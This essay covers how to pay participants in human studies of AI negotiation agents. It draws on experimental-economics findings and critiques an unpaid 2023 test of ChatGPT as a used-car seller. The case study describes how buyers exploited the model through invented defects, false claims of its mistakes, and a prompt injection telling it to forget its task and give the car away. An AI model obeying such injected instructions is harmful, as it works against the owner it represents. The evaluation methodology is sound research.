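# Designing incentive-compatible human studies for evaluating AI negotiation agents

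## How experimental economics uses payment

AI negotiation agents are programs that bargain over prices and terms on behalf of a person or a firm. Today they are mostly large language models given a goal and instructions. Researchers evaluate them partly by having people bargain with them, to learn how an agent fares against ordinary customers, how easily a determined customer can talk it into a bad deal, and how far it can move people towards choices they would not have made alone. A human study is incentive-compatible when its payment rule makes it in participants' financial interest to pursue the goal the researchers want to measure. The practice comes from experimental economics, where such payment has been nearly a requirement for publication for decades.

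Suppose a participant uses imaginary money to buy a used camera from an AI seller. The seller asks 90. She could write four more messages and perhaps get the camera for 60, but writing them takes time and she doesn't keep the savings. If she settles at 85, the transcript alone won't show whether the seller was tough or the buyer was bored. *Method in Experiment* (Smith, 2002) points out that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary hypotheses, including that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions are clear. When people fail to exploit an agent, then, the agent may be robust, or the payoffs may have been too small for anyone to try.

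*The Method of Experimental Economics* (Croson, 2005) explains to negotiation researchers why economists pay participants according to their decisions. Many negotiation researchers instead give every participant the same sum or course credit, whatever they do. Economic theories predict what people do when they face particular payoffs, so a test of a theory has to give participants those payoffs. This argument only partly applies to AI agents, since someone who tests a shopping agent is seldom testing a theory of rational choice. But the researcher still needs to control incentives, so that the agent's opponents care about a low price roughly as much as customers spending their own money would.

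### Turning points into cash

Suppose the camera is worth 100 points to the buyer and costs the seller 40. The surplus, the total gain from a deal, is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, or 60 points. The price only determines how the two sides split it. Each side also has a reservation value, the worst price it can accept without losing points, which is 100 for the buyer and 40 for the seller. At a price of 70, the buyer gains 100 − 70 = 30 points and the seller gains 70 − 40 = 30.

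In an unpaid study, the points a participant earns have no cash value. Smith's method ties them to money by giving the good an induced value, which is the sum the experimenter promises to pay the participant for it. The good itself, such as a camera, doesn't need to exist. If the experimenter promises to redeem it for 100 points and the participant buys it for 70, the experimenter pays the 30-point difference in cash at a fixed rate, say 10 cents a point.

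| Outcome | Buyer's points | Buyer's cash | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 45 | 55 | $5.50 | 5 |
| Price of 70 | 30 | $3.00 | 30 |
| Price of 95 | 5 | $0.50 | 55 |
| No deal | 0 | $0.00 | 0 |

Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, compared the item in this artificial-looking arrangement to a company share. Both are intangible, and people value them because they entitle the owner to money. Without a right to the cash, a participant has no more reason to buy the item than an investor would have to buy Chrysler stock with no claim on Chrysler's earnings.

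The method works even if the experimenter does not know how much each participant values money. Let *M* be the cash that an action earns and *u*(*M*) the participant's private utility from it. If *u* always rises with *M*, the action that earns the most money also brings the most utility, whatever the shape of *u*. When earnings are uncertain, the best action also depends on the participant's attitude to risk. Suppose the buyer can accept a price of 70 now or hold out for 60 at the risk of losing the deal. Accepting earns a certain 30 points, while holding out earns 40 points with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. A buyer who cares only about average earnings holds out when *p* exceeds 0.75. A cautious buyer whose utility is the square root of her earnings holds out only when *p* exceeds about 0.87.

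Experimenters can try to remove that difference by paying in lottery tickets, where each point adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a $10 prize. Under standard expected utility theory, every buyer's threshold then returns to 0.75. Cox and Sadiraj (2018), in *Incentives*, report conflicting evidence on whether this works. They also note that a researcher may prefer to leave people's risk attitudes alone. That seems the better choice for testing how an agent copes with real customers.

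### Smith's conditions

Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, based the method on nonsatiation and listed complications that could undermine it: the effort of taking part, concern for other people's earnings, and the pleasure of the game. In a longer 1982 article, reprinted in a later collection as Smith (1991), *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*, he added conditions named saliency, dominance and privacy, and credited all three to the economist Louis Wilde.

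Nonsatiation means that a participant always prefers more of the reward to less. Cash at 10 cents a point meets this condition because the buyer always prefers a lower price. Course credit can violate it. If a student needs 20 points for full credit and earns them at a price of 80, she has no reason to push the price lower, and the agent will seem to refuse to go below 80.

Saliency is the requirement that earnings depend on a participant's actions in a way the participant understands. For example, a buyer has a salient reward if she earns 10 cents for every point between her value and the price, and has learned how this works through two practice bargains. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes by Healy, points out that a $5 show-up fee is not salient. The buyer receives it whether she agrees to a price of 45, a price of 95 or no deal at all. Payment can also lack saliency when it depends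 on the buyer's actions but she doesn't understand how. If researchers promise "a bonus for good negotiators", she cannot tell whether a low price, a quick deal or good manners will earn it.

Higher stakes do not reliably correct a misunderstanding of the rules. Cox and Sadiraj describe an experiment in which people sold a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2, under a rule that made asking exactly $2 the best strategy. Yet participants asked for more when the experimenters drew random offers from a range with a higher maximum. The choices of 111 of the 244 participants suggested that they had mistaken the rule for an ordinary auction. People who are confident in such a mistake may keep making it even at ten times the pay, and practice is more likely to help.

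Dominance is the requirement that earnings be large enough to outweigh effort, boredom and other private motives. Rosch, Fooks and colleagues (2019) include the wish to please the experimenter among those motives, and warn that badly set payments make responses noisier, which makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. Dominance depends on how much more participants earn by trying than by not trying. If five more minutes of haggling would lower the price from 70 to 60, a buyer paid 10 cents a point would earn an extra $1.00, or $12 an hour. At a tenth of a cent a point, the buyer would earn only one cent more, however large the show-up fee. Croson suggests that average pay should roughly match the hourly wage of a campus job, and that an undergraduate will think hard when about twenty dollars separate a right decision from a wrong one. The 10-cent rate comes reasonably close to the wage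 standard, but the $1.00 it adds is far less than twenty dollars.

When payoffs are hypothetical, experimenters can mistake boredom for a preference. Cox and Sadiraj describe an auction in which the price on a clock started at $16 and fell by 5 cents a second. Sellers of a gamble worth $3.85 on average had to wait 243 seconds for the clock to reach that price. Many of those playing for hypothetical money left early, and the experimenters could only record this as a high asking price. Those playing for real money stayed long enough for their prices to agree with their other choices. For similar reasons, Smith paid traders in some market experiments a 5-cent commission on each deal, on top of their profit. Without the commission, a buyer who can only trade at her reservation value earns nothing for the effort of trading.

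Privacy requires that each participant know only their own earnings, so that concern for others' earnings does not affect their choices. The camera bargain meets this requirement if the buyer sees only her value of 100 and the seller sees only the cost of 40, but not if each sees both numbers. In early experiments on competing sellers, which Cox and Sadiraj summarize, Fouraker and Siegel distinguished people who maximize their own payoff, people who maximize their own payoff minus the other's, and people who maximize the sum. At a price of 80, the buyer gains 20 and the seller gains 40. A buyer who maximizes the difference scores this as −20 and prefers no deal. A buyer who maximizes the sum scores every price from 40 to 100 as 60, so she has no reason to haggle.

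With an AI seller, no one is paid for the seller's points unless the researchers name a human beneficiary, a real person who receives the agent's earnings. Participants may bargain differently once they know that such a person exists. Privacy is also the condition that researchers have most reason to drop, because they can't study whether people deal fairly with an agent if they hide its earnings from participants.

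Unpaid studies can still produce useful results. Smith accepted in 1980 that participants may enjoy imaginary profits, and that this does no harm as long as they enjoy larger ones more. He expected unpaid results to vary more than paid ones with the experimenter, the group and the difficulty of the task. Gneezy goes further in *Experimental methods*, a 2026 critique, arguing that the theory of induced value largely ignores how money interacts with the motives participants already have. A small payment may even suggest to them that the task is unimportant. People who like to haggle could well try hard without pay, and the evidence on whether payment changes behavior is mixed.

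### Two meanings of "incentive-compatible"

Economists use "incentive-compatible" to describe both ways of paying participants and rules of trade. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if a participant does best by acting on the goal or preference the study means to measure. Pay can be salient and large without being incentive-compatible. If researchers pay a buyer $3 for every deal she closes, whatever the price, she does best by accepting the first offer, so the study measures how fast she closes deals.

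Payment rules can fail in subtler ways when one person makes many decisions. Cox and Sadiraj call a rule incompatible if someone who prefers one option in a single decision has reason to choose another when that decision is one of several. Suppose a buyer prefers a certain 30 points to an even chance of 40, but plays ten bargains and is paid only for the best one. If she gambles every time, she will end with 40 points unless all ten gambles fail, which happens about once in a thousand tries. She therefore gambles throughout and looks like a far bolder negotiator than she is. A common alternative is random-round payment, in which the experimenter pays for one round, drawn at random after the last round ends.

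The other meaning comes from the theory of trading mechanisms, the rules that turn what buyers and sellers report into a trade and a price. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) calls a mechanism incentive-compatible if each side does best by reporting its true valuation when it expects the other to do the same. Splitting the difference is not incentive-compatible. If the buyer truthfully reports 100 and the seller truthfully reports 40, the price is 70, but if the buyer claims that she values the camera at only 80, the price drops to 60 and she gains 10 points. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the two sides' possible valuations overlap, no incentive-compatible mechanism that leaves neither side expecting a loss can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Their proof relies on assumptions about utility that *Efficient Bilateral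 Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) later relaxed.

A study's payment can be incentive-compatible even if the bargaining rewards bluffing. A buyer who is paid her value minus the price has a reason to understate what the camera is worth to her, and a researcher testing whether an agent detects such bluffing needs her to do so. From here on, "incentive-compatible" refers to payment.

### What the studies try to measure

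Because the experimenter sets the buyer's value at 100 and the seller's cost at 40, researchers can calculate exactly what each side earns from a bargain. The simplest measure is the agent's average earnings against ordinary people, with each impasse (a negotiation that ends without a deal) counted as zero. A mild seller that closes nine in ten negotiations at a price of 70 earns 27 points on average. A tough one that holds out for 80 and closes six in ten earns 24. To judge these figures, researchers need a human baseline, which is how well people do in the agent's role when they face similar buyers under the same pay. If human sellers average 25, only the mild agent beats them.

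Exploitability is how much more than a fair or intended share a motivated person can take from an agent. If the agent's owner intends an even split and a determined buyer brings the price down from 70 to 45, she gets 55 points instead of 30. Exploitability is then at least 25, since a more inventive buyer might do better. It may barely show in an average price. For example, an agent may sell at 70 to ninety-nine people and at 41 to the hundredth, but if the hundredth posts the winning message online, the others can use it too.

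An agent can also gain at people's expense. If the camera sells for 90, the agent's side earns 50 points and the buyer earns 10, so the agent's side gets 20 points more than it would from an even split. That price could result from the agent's skill, from false claims about the camera, or from a buyer who stopped bargaining early.

Persuasive power is how much an agent changes people's choices, so measuring it requires a comparison group that doesn't talk to the agent. Suppose 30 percent of shoppers choose the more expensive of two cameras after only reading the listings, 45 percent after talking to an agent, and 40 percent after talking to a human salesperson. The agent's persuasive power is then 15 percentage points, compared with 10 for the salesperson.

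Induced value works poorly for this last measure. If a buyer knows that the experimenter will redeem the camera for 100 points, praising its lens won't change what it is worth to her. The agent can influence only her beliefs about the seller's cost or her chances of a better offer. To study persuasion about a good's worth, researchers have to use home-grown value, the value a participant already places on a real good. They then no longer know the exact surplus, which they need to calculate the other measures.

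## What payment changes when people bargain with people

The norm of paying participants in cash owes much to bargaining experiments that the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker published in 1960. Gneezy credits them with establishing the view that experimental findings are valid only if participants earn cash. In their own experiments, however, raising the stakes did not significantly change average profits, though it made profits vary much less from one pair of bargainers to the next.

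### Siegel and Fouraker's experiments

Siegel and Fouraker studied bilateral monopoly, a market with one buyer and one seller. Each pair had to agree on a price and a quantity. The quantity determined how much profit the two could make together, and the price divided it between them. Suppose a pair makes $12 together by trading nine units but only $10 by trading eight or ten. If they are about to trade eight, some price for nine units would leave both better off. Nine is the Pareto-optimal quantity because no change from it could leave both better off. When each side knew only its own profits, the pair had to find that quantity through their offers.

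The experimenters raised the stakes by increasing what a pair lost if it missed the best quantity by one unit. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, put this loss at 49 to 78 cents in the low-stakes version and $2.91 in the high-stakes version, in 1997 dollars. They report no significant difference in average profit, but the variance of profits fell from 2,426 to 92. If those figures are in cents, the standard deviation fell from about 49 cents to about 10. The numbers are doubtful because the same table gives average profits of 267 and 44 cents, which seem too far apart for the difference to be insignificant.

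In their 1960 experiments, Siegel and Fouraker varied the reward for finding the most profitable deal rather than the reward for winning a bigger share of it. In the camera bargain, only one unit is for sale, so the two sides can lose surplus only by failing to reach a deal. The 1960 experiments are therefore weak evidence on whether a buyer haggles harder when she keeps the savings.

Their 1963 experiments come closer, because Camerer and Hogarth report prices for them. Prices and quantities again had the same averages under higher pay, but varied less. However, the high-pay round was the last of 21, so practice alone could explain the reduced variation. In auction experiments that Camerer and Hogarth cite, one session of experience narrowed the spread of bids about as much as a ten- or twentyfold increase in pay.

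Siegel and Fouraker concluded that bargainers tend towards the Pareto-optimal quantity even when each knows only their own profits. Swinth (1969) argued in *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making* that artifacts in the results severely limit how far they generalize.

The rule for earning money can matter more than the amount. The 1963 experiments also covered competing sellers. Cox and Sadiraj report that these sellers cooperated when pairs earned a bonus for a high joint profit, and competed when the bonus went to whichever seller earned more. A prize for the best negotiator in an AI study would likewise give participants a reason to care about rank. In theory, it would also encourage them to gamble, since finishing second earns nothing.

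### What the reviews found

Experimenters have since varied pay in many other tasks. Smith and Walker (1993), in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, surveyed 31 studies and found that higher rewards reduced the variance of results around the predicted outcome in nearly all of them, and in several also moved the average closer to the prediction. They attribute this to people weighing the reward for a good decision against the effort of making it.

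Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that compared no, low or high performance pay. Most often, pay had no effect on average performance, though it frequently reduced the variance. Cox and Sadiraj counted 22 of these studies in which pay improved average performance, 28 that found no effect and 9 in which pay worsened it. The rest had no agreed standard of performance, or the experimenters had changed something else along with the pay. Camerer and Hogarth caution that they did not sample the studies at random and that small studies can miss real effects, so pay may have affected performance in some of the 28 studies that found no effect.

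Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, reviewed 186 studies of decision-making from a single psychology journal. They concluded that payment often brings decisions closer to the optimum and can make data much less variable. Gneezy points out that only ten of the 186 studies varied payment and so could test its effect. In five of those ten, the researchers found no significant main effect on performance.

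Pay may also increase the amount of work people do without improving its quality. Camerer and Hogarth describe a meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues that included 41 studies of output. In most of them, people produced significantly more for higher pay. Only six studies measured quality, and the effect there was weak. A paid buyer might similarly send an AI seller more messages without getting a lower price.

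Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing performance pay changed average behavior more often than raising existing pay did. This is the most useful pattern in their review for judging unpaid studies of AI negotiators. In bargaining, however, they found that average behavior changed little at any level of pay. They suggest that a bargainer's choices reflect how self-interested she is and how well she understands her bargaining power, and that money does little to alter either. Some problems are also too hard for effort to help. In one experiment, buyers bid for a company whose seller knew more than they did. Real money did not improve their bids and made them more variable.

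Pay may affect haggling by chat more than these experiments suggest. Many of them asked people for a single number, whereas a buyer who wants 20 points off an AI seller's price may have to write ten messages. Camerer and Hogarth found that pay helps most in tasks where effort improves results, including clerical work so dull that people otherwise stop trying. Long negotiations could become that dull, at least for people who don't enjoy them.

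Payment that narrows the spread of people's answers is useful even if the average doesn't change. In one experiment on how much people would pay for a ticket, higher stakes halved the standard deviation without changing the average. A study with half the standard deviation needs only about a quarter as many participants to detect the same difference between two agents. Camerer and Hogarth suspect that payment mostly removes extreme answers given by people who weren't thinking.

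### Offers and rejections in ultimatum games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer very little. In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often reject low offers.

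Forsythe and colleagues compared hypothetical money with $5 and $10, and Hoffman and colleagues compared $10 with $100. Slonim and Roth ran their experiment in the Slovak Republic, where they could afford stakes that were large for the participants. The table draws on Camerer and Hogarth's summary and, for the offers in Slonim and Roth's experiment, on Gneezy's summary.

| Experiment | Sum to divide | Offers | Responses |
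|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues | Hypothetical, $5, $10 | 40%, 45%, 47% on average | No difference in the lowest share accepted |
| Hoffman and colleagues, with random roles | $10, $100 | 44%, 44% on average | No significant difference |
| Slonim and Roth | $1.90, $9.70, $48.40 | No effect of stakes | Responders rejected 44%, 19% and 13% of offers between 25% and 40% |

Rejecting an offer of 30 percent cost Slonim and Roth's responders 57 cents at the lowest stakes and $14.52 at the highest. Fewer people reject unfair offers when rejecting costs them more, which Gneezy compares to the law of demand. Andersen and colleagues found the same pattern in Northeast India, where rejections of low offers fell significantly as the sums grew very large. According to Cox and Sadiraj, Andersen and colleagues think earlier researchers missed the effect because proposers rarely offered less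 than 20 percent, so responders had few very low offers to reject.

Slonim and Roth's proposers could probably have earned more by offering less when the stakes were high. Suppose that responders reject a 30 percent offer at the average rate for its range and always accept an even split. At the lowest stakes, a proposer who asks for 70 percent gets it 56 percent of the time, for an average of 39 percent of the money, so she does better with an even split. At the highest stakes, she gets it 87 percent of the time, for an average of 61 percent, which is more than an even split would give her. Yet offers did not change with the stakes. Perhaps proposers did not know how responders would react, did not want to risk a large sum, or thought an even split was fair.

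The broader evidence also suggests that higher stakes have at most a small effect on offers. Larney, Rotella and Barclay, in a meta-analysis cited by Gneezy, found no strong evidence that proposers offer smaller shares at high stakes, although Oosterbeek and colleagues, who surveyed 37 studies, found that shares fell as the sum grew. In a longer bargaining game, where people alternated offers over a sum that shrank with each rejection, Neelin and colleagues found that tripling the stakes left the average offer at 34 percent.

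If stakes affect rejections more than they affect offers, average agreed prices can fail to show the effect of payment. An AI seller that insists on a high price might look reckless in a study with trivial stakes, where buyers walk away to make a point, but do much better when walking away costs them $15.

### Hypothetical and real money

Whether the money is real affects people's generosity more when the other side can't reject the offer. In the dictator game, one person decides how much to give and the other must accept it. Forsythe and colleagues' participants gave away 48 percent of hypothetical money on average, but 28 percent of a real $5 and 23 percent of a real $10. In the ultimatum game, their real offers were no lower than the hypothetical ones, probably because low offers risked rejection. However, Gneezy cites a $10 dictator experiment by Ben-Ner and colleagues in which real money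 made no significant difference, and refers readers to a 2017 survey by Karagözoğlu and Urhan for more of these mixed results.

The chance of being paid may matter too. Dictators in Sefton's experiment gave $2.15 when the money was hypothetical, $2.06 when they had a one-in-four chance of playing for real, and $1.23 when payment was certain. Under random-round payment everyone earns something, but each decision has only a small chance of counting. Camerer and Hogarth thought random payment was roughly as good as paying for every choice when the choices are simple, but they wanted more careful tests.

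Real money can also make people more cautious. Holt and Laury had participants choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and multiplied the prizes by up to 90. Gneezy reports that people became significantly more risk-averse when the larger prizes were real, while larger hypothetical prizes had little effect. Holding out for a better price risks an impasse, so real money gives a buyer a stronger reason both to haggle and to take a safe deal. These two effects could cancel out in an average price.

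### Gneezy's case against payment as a rule

Gneezy wants payment to remain standard in experimental economics but objects to making it a condition of publication, partly because of how it can affect effort. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, people who earned a small amount for answering IQ questions did worse than people who earned nothing for their answers, and worse than people who earned larger amounts. Psychologists call this crowding out, because payment displaces people's own reasons for trying. A bonus of a few cents on top of a flat fee could similarly reduce the motivation of people who would have enjoyed outwitting an AI seller.

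Very large payments can also worsen performance. Ariely and colleagues found that people offered very high rewards sometimes did worse on tasks that required memory, creativity or motor skill. This choking under pressure may happen because people become too agitated or monitor themselves too closely. Even moderate prizes can hurt when a problem calls for an unusual idea. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by Glucksberg in which prizes for speed raised the number of people who solved an easy puzzle from 26 to 30, but reduced the number who solved a harder version from 22 to 16. A bonus might similarly make buyers more persistent without helping them think of the unusual message that gets an agent to sell below cost.

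Gneezy's objection that induced value ignores people's existing motives matters most when a researcher wants to study those motives. People give up money to punish unfairness or to return a favor. If a study pays buyers for every point they take from an AI seller, the buyers may conclude that they aren't supposed to consider fairness, and the researchers will learn little about how people would normally treat the seller. Complicated payment rules can also distort what people report. Danz and colleagues tested a rule designed to reward people for reporting their true beliefs, and found that explaining the rewards in detail led to more false reports.

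Gneezy also suggests that money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. Murphy and colleagues, in a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that the median ratio of what people said they would pay to what they actually paid was 1.35. By this reasoning, an unpaid study may be good enough to show which of two agents is the tougher seller, but much less suitable for estimating how many dollars a determined customer could take from either one.

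Two experimental economists replied to Gneezy in private messages that the 2026 article prints. James Cox responded to the complaint that induced-value experiments reveal little about the world outside the laboratory. He argued that a theory that fails in such an experiment has failed, and that different results in the field are no reason to disregard that failure. This is a good defense of testing theories, but it is less useful for predicting how a shopping agent will do with real customers. Dan Friedman objected to any suggestion that experimental economists think people care only about money. He is right that critics often attack a caricature, but his objection doesn't address the evidence on small payments.

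Cox and Sadiraj make a stronger case for paying, based on dominance. With higher pay, a buyer is less likely to settle just because she is tired of typing. They also describe a case in which stakes greatly changed average behavior. In the centipede game, players take turns either to stop and take the larger part of a growing pot or to pass. Rapoport and colleagues ran a three-player version in which everyone got nothing if nobody stopped. In the last 15 of 60 rounds, players ended 72 percent of games at the first move when the top prize was $2,560, compared with 2.6 percent when it was $25.60. But in another experiment, students playing for ten times the usual stakes behaved much like earlier participants.

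### Would the same happen with a machine?

The narrower spread seems the most likely of these findings to carry over to bargaining with an AI agent. It probably comes from participants being attentive, and people can lose interest in a program as easily as in a person. For the same reason, going from a flat fee to some performance pay should matter more than going from modest to generous pay. Even this could fail at first, while agents are still a novelty and people try to trick them for fun.

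The results on rejections are a less reliable guide to bargaining with AI. Rejecting a person's low offer costs that person money, but rejecting an AI seller's offer costs nobody else anything unless a person receives the AI's earnings. People may therefore see less point in punishing the seller and accept bad prices even at low stakes, in which case higher pay would change little. They could also resent a low offer more when it comes from a machine. The dictator results may not carry over either, because people who give away imaginary money still imagine someone receiving it.

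In the ultimatum and buyer-seller experiments, people bargained with people, so applying the results to machines is an assumption. Smith points out that no theory predicts in which situations pay will change behavior, or how much pay that will take. Anyone who dislikes a result can therefore say that the stakes were too low, and if a tenfold increase changes nothing, ask for a hundredfold one. Camerer and Hogarth proposed that researchers compare different pay conditions where past evidence is mixed. With an AI negotiator, that means paying some people a flat fee and others a share of the surplus to bargain with the same agent.

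## An unpaid test of ChatGPT as a car seller

*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) describes 41 negotiations in which visitors to a public event in central Europe haggled with ChatGPT over an imaginary used car. It was one of the first tests of a chatbot as a seller. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the prices are now mostly of historical interest. The transcripts still matter because they contain striking failures, and because readers can easily draw conclusions from them that an unpaid study can't support.

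### The game and its prices

The researchers told each visitor that the car was worth between 10,000 and 50,000 dollars, that the seller was ChatGPT, and that the goal was to pay as little as possible. ChatGPT was given the same range as the going price for similar cars and had to open at 45,000 dollars. Its instructions were to maximize the price and negotiate hard, but also to agree on a fair price. The instructions included no minimum price, although the researchers had tried one of 30,000 dollars in pre-tests.

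These instructions partly conflict. ChatGPT often proposed meeting in the middle between its own price and the buyer's offer, which a seller seeking a fair price might do but a seller maximizing the price should not. This rewards low offers, because if the seller asks 45,000, lowering the offer from 15,000 to 5,000 lowers the midpoint from 30,000 to 25,000. Since the researchers never specified what share the seller's side should keep, it is hard to tell how much of a low price was due to exploitation and how much to what ChatGPT treated as fair.

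Negotiations lasted about 8.4 minutes on average, and about 60 percent ended in a deal. In another 20 percent, the participant broke off the negotiation, and in the rest, both sides agreed not to trade. The average price was about 21,700 dollars, with a standard deviation of 11,300. About 10 percent of participants got a price below 10,000 dollars.

The average price of 21,700 may include negotiations that ended without a deal. The researchers' statistical analysis of prices covers all 41 negotiations, although only about 25 ended in a deal, so they must have assigned a price to the failed ones too, perhaps the last offer. If the average includes those prices, it is harder to interpret because it mixes agreed prices with prices that buyers refused to pay.

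Versions of the paper also differ on how many participants got below the midpoint of 30,000. In the first version, about half failed to do so. But the same passage places most participants between 10,000 and 30,000 and about a tenth below 10,000, which adds up to more than 100 percent. A later version changes the half to a quarter, which leaves about 65 percent in the middle band and fits the other figures. Schneider and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in Porto in 2024.

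### Who got the most extreme deals

Some of the paper's most striking examples came from a conversation with a pre-test participant and from failures the researchers found themselves, rather than from visitors.

| Outcome | Obtained by |
|---|---|
| The seller gives the car away | Apparently a visitor |
| The seller gives the car away and owes the buyer $379.17 | The pre-test participant |
| The seller keeps the car and pays the buyer $37,000 | The researchers |

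The pre-test participant seems to have supplied several of the other examples. In one excerpt, the buyer moves the sale to a country where the car would supposedly be almost worthless. In another, the buyer repeats a complaint about a missing safety feature until the price falls to $20.83. In the excerpt with the negative price, ChatGPT starts from exactly $20.83 and deducts $400 for a set of tires. The matching amounts suggest that these excerpts are stages of one long conversation, though a reader could easily take them for the work of three different people.

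It is also unclear whether the tenth of participants who got below 10,000 includes the pre-test participant. A tenth of 41 is about four people. Without that participant, it might be three, or about 7 percent.

### How buyers won concessions

The simplest successful tactic was to invent defects. ChatGPT accepted each claim and lowered the price, even after it had called an earlier price final. It sometimes gave a second discount for the same defect when the buyer repeated the complaint. Buyers could also gain by saying that ChatGPT had made a mistake, since it tended to apologize and then calculate a lower price. Only one visitor did this, apparently by accident.

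Other buyers asked for favors, or for money off in exchange for selling the car's accessories. One buyer restarted a finished negotiation by proposing a payment plan totaling $4,400. ChatGPT accepted, although its previous offer was $40,000.

Some visitors instead tried to override the seller's instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. The buyer who got the car for free told ChatGPT to forget its task and play a character who would have to give the car away. Another visitor also tried to make it forget its instructions but got nothing, because ChatGPT treated this as a request to stop the game.

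Some of ChatGPT's gullibility came from the study's design. ChatGPT had no description of the car, so it made up the brand, age and condition, and it could not check a claim about rust or torn seats. Since both sides were making up the car, a buyer who mentioned rust may have been joining in rather than lying. A shop's agent would normally have a description of the goods, and a fair test of whether it believes false claims would provide one.

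ChatGPT's concessions were usually small, and twice it raised its price for no apparent reason. When it refused two or more times to lower its price, buyers often gave up.

### What participants had at stake

The study's first departure from Smith's conditions is that it gave the car no induced value. A buyer can't infer from a range of 10,000 to 50,000 dollars what this car is worth to her. At the average price of 21,700, she would gain 8,300 if the car is worth 30,000 to her, but she would lose 6,700 if it is worth 15,000, so in that case she should walk away. The seller had no stated cost either, so the study has no reservation values and no surplus to divide. Its closest thing to a measure of a bad sale is a price "below 10,000".

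Nonsatiation and saliency both fail because participants earned nothing. The researchers told them to minimize the price, and many presumably tried, but they could stop once they felt they had done well enough. If they had kept the savings, they would have gained from every further dollar they took off the price.

There is direct evidence that dominance failed too. The researchers talked informally with about half of the participants afterwards. Some who had broken off the negotiation said they were satisfied with the price, although they thought they could have lowered it further by continuing. Others had become frustrated. With money at stake, the satisfied participants would have had a reason to write a few more messages, and some of the frustrated ones might have kept going.

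Schneider and colleagues also infer from their statistical analysis that people gave up too early. They cite a p-value of 0.045 for the link between breaking off and paying more, which would be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In their table, however, 0.045 is the upper end of the confidence interval, and the p-value is 0.109. Participants' own explanations of why they stopped are better evidence.

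Participants lost no money by walking away or by accepting a terrible price. A visitor who agreed to pay 40,000 dollars went home with as much money as one who got the car for free. Lying had no consequences either, since no seller lost income and no one would inspect the car. People may already hesitate less to take advantage of a machine. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people. A paid study could leave lying unpunished or penalize it, for instance by giving the seller an accurate description of the goods and letting it break off talks with a buyer it catches in a lie. The choice should depend on what consequences real customers would face for lying.

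Privacy in Smith's sense hardly applies, because there were no earnings to hide. The lack of ordinary privacy matters more. The researchers placed the screens where passers-by could watch, and many did. An audience may encourage some people to try something outrageous and make others too embarrassed to threaten or lie. Bystanders could also copy a trick they had seen work, and the researchers would then count one discovery twice.

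In about a quarter of the negotiations, two people played as a team. The paper's abstract reports 41 individuals, but with about ten pairs the number was probably closer to 51. Two people can suggest ideas to each other and urge each other on, so a pair's price is a poor guide to what either person would have got alone.

Finally, the participants were volunteers who were attending an event about digitalization, saw the game announced on a screen, and asked to play. They may have been more interested in testing a chatbot's limits than ordinary car buyers would be, which could have partly made up for the lack of pay. But people who play out of curiosity may stop once they have satisfied it, perhaps after one amusing answer.

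### Finding a weakness and estimating its frequency

None of these problems casts doubt on whether the failures occurred. One genuine transcript is enough to show that GPT-3.5 could agree to give away a car it had been told to sell for as much as possible. This holds whether or not the buyer was paid, and whether she was a visitor or one of the researchers. People who want to know what can go wrong are right to include the pre-test conversation and to keep probing the agent themselves.

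Estimating how often buyers will find such a weakness requires a different kind of study, in which researchers recruit a defined group of buyers with roughly the same motives as customers and count attempts as well as successes. Suppose a trick works half the time. If 8 of 41 unpaid visitors try it, 4 succeed, or about 10 percent of all visitors. If payment leads 24 of the 41 to try it, 12 succeed, or 29 percent, although the agent hasn't changed. Payment could also lower the rate if buyers feared that the experimenters would refuse to honor a price won by a trick.

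Schneider and colleagues do not report how many visitors tried each tactic, so a reader can't tell whether a trick rarely works or was rarely used. The estimate is imprecise even for unpaid visitors at similar events. If 4 of 41 got below 10,000, the usual 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 4 to 23 percent. That range reflects only chance, not the difference between curious visitors and people spending money.

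An unpaid test can reveal a weakness, as this one did, but it gives little reassurance when it finds none. If no visitor had got below 10,000, a shop could not have concluded that ChatGPT was safe, because visitors had so little reason to keep looking.

The success rate in a first test may also understate the eventual damage to a shop. Fortune (2024) reported on people haggling over the price of a mattress with Nibble, a bargaining bot for online shops. One buyer was surprised at how easily he got a discount, and expected people to start sharing guides to the best price. Such guides would make a single successful transcript more alarming than a rate of one in 41 suggests, especially since shop agents have since given away real goods.

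### The supposed literacy gap

Based on the wide range of prices, Schneider and colleagues suggest that some people lack the skill to deal with language models, and that chatbots could widen the gap between those who get good prices and those who don't. Both claims are plausible, but the study can't establish them.

The researchers did not measure participants' AI literacy, so they could not check whether more literate people paid less. Their statistical analysis relates price to features of the conversation, such as message length. They report that participants who wrote shorter messages got lower prices. But the coefficient for message length in their table is negative, and they interpret the negative coefficient for closing a deal as meaning a lower price. By that interpretation, longer messages are associated with lower prices. Either result could reflect effort as easily as skill.

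Differences in effort are a serious alternative explanation. Higher pay narrowed the spread of results among Siegel and Fouraker's bargainers and in many other tasks. Some of the standard deviation of $11,300 probably comes from people who stopped after a few messages because they had no reason to go on. Some will also have come from luck, since a language model can respond differently to the same message, and from the difference between playing alone and playing as a pair.

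Even a real difference in skill might have nothing to do with AI, since some people are also better at haggling with human car dealers. To identify a gap in AI literacy, researchers would have to test participants' knowledge of AI beforehand, pay them according to the price they negotiated, and have each bargain several times with both a chatbot and a human seller. If the same people did well every time against both, they would be good hagglers in general. If a person's price varied from one chatbot negotiation to the next as much as prices varied between people, most of the spread would be luck.

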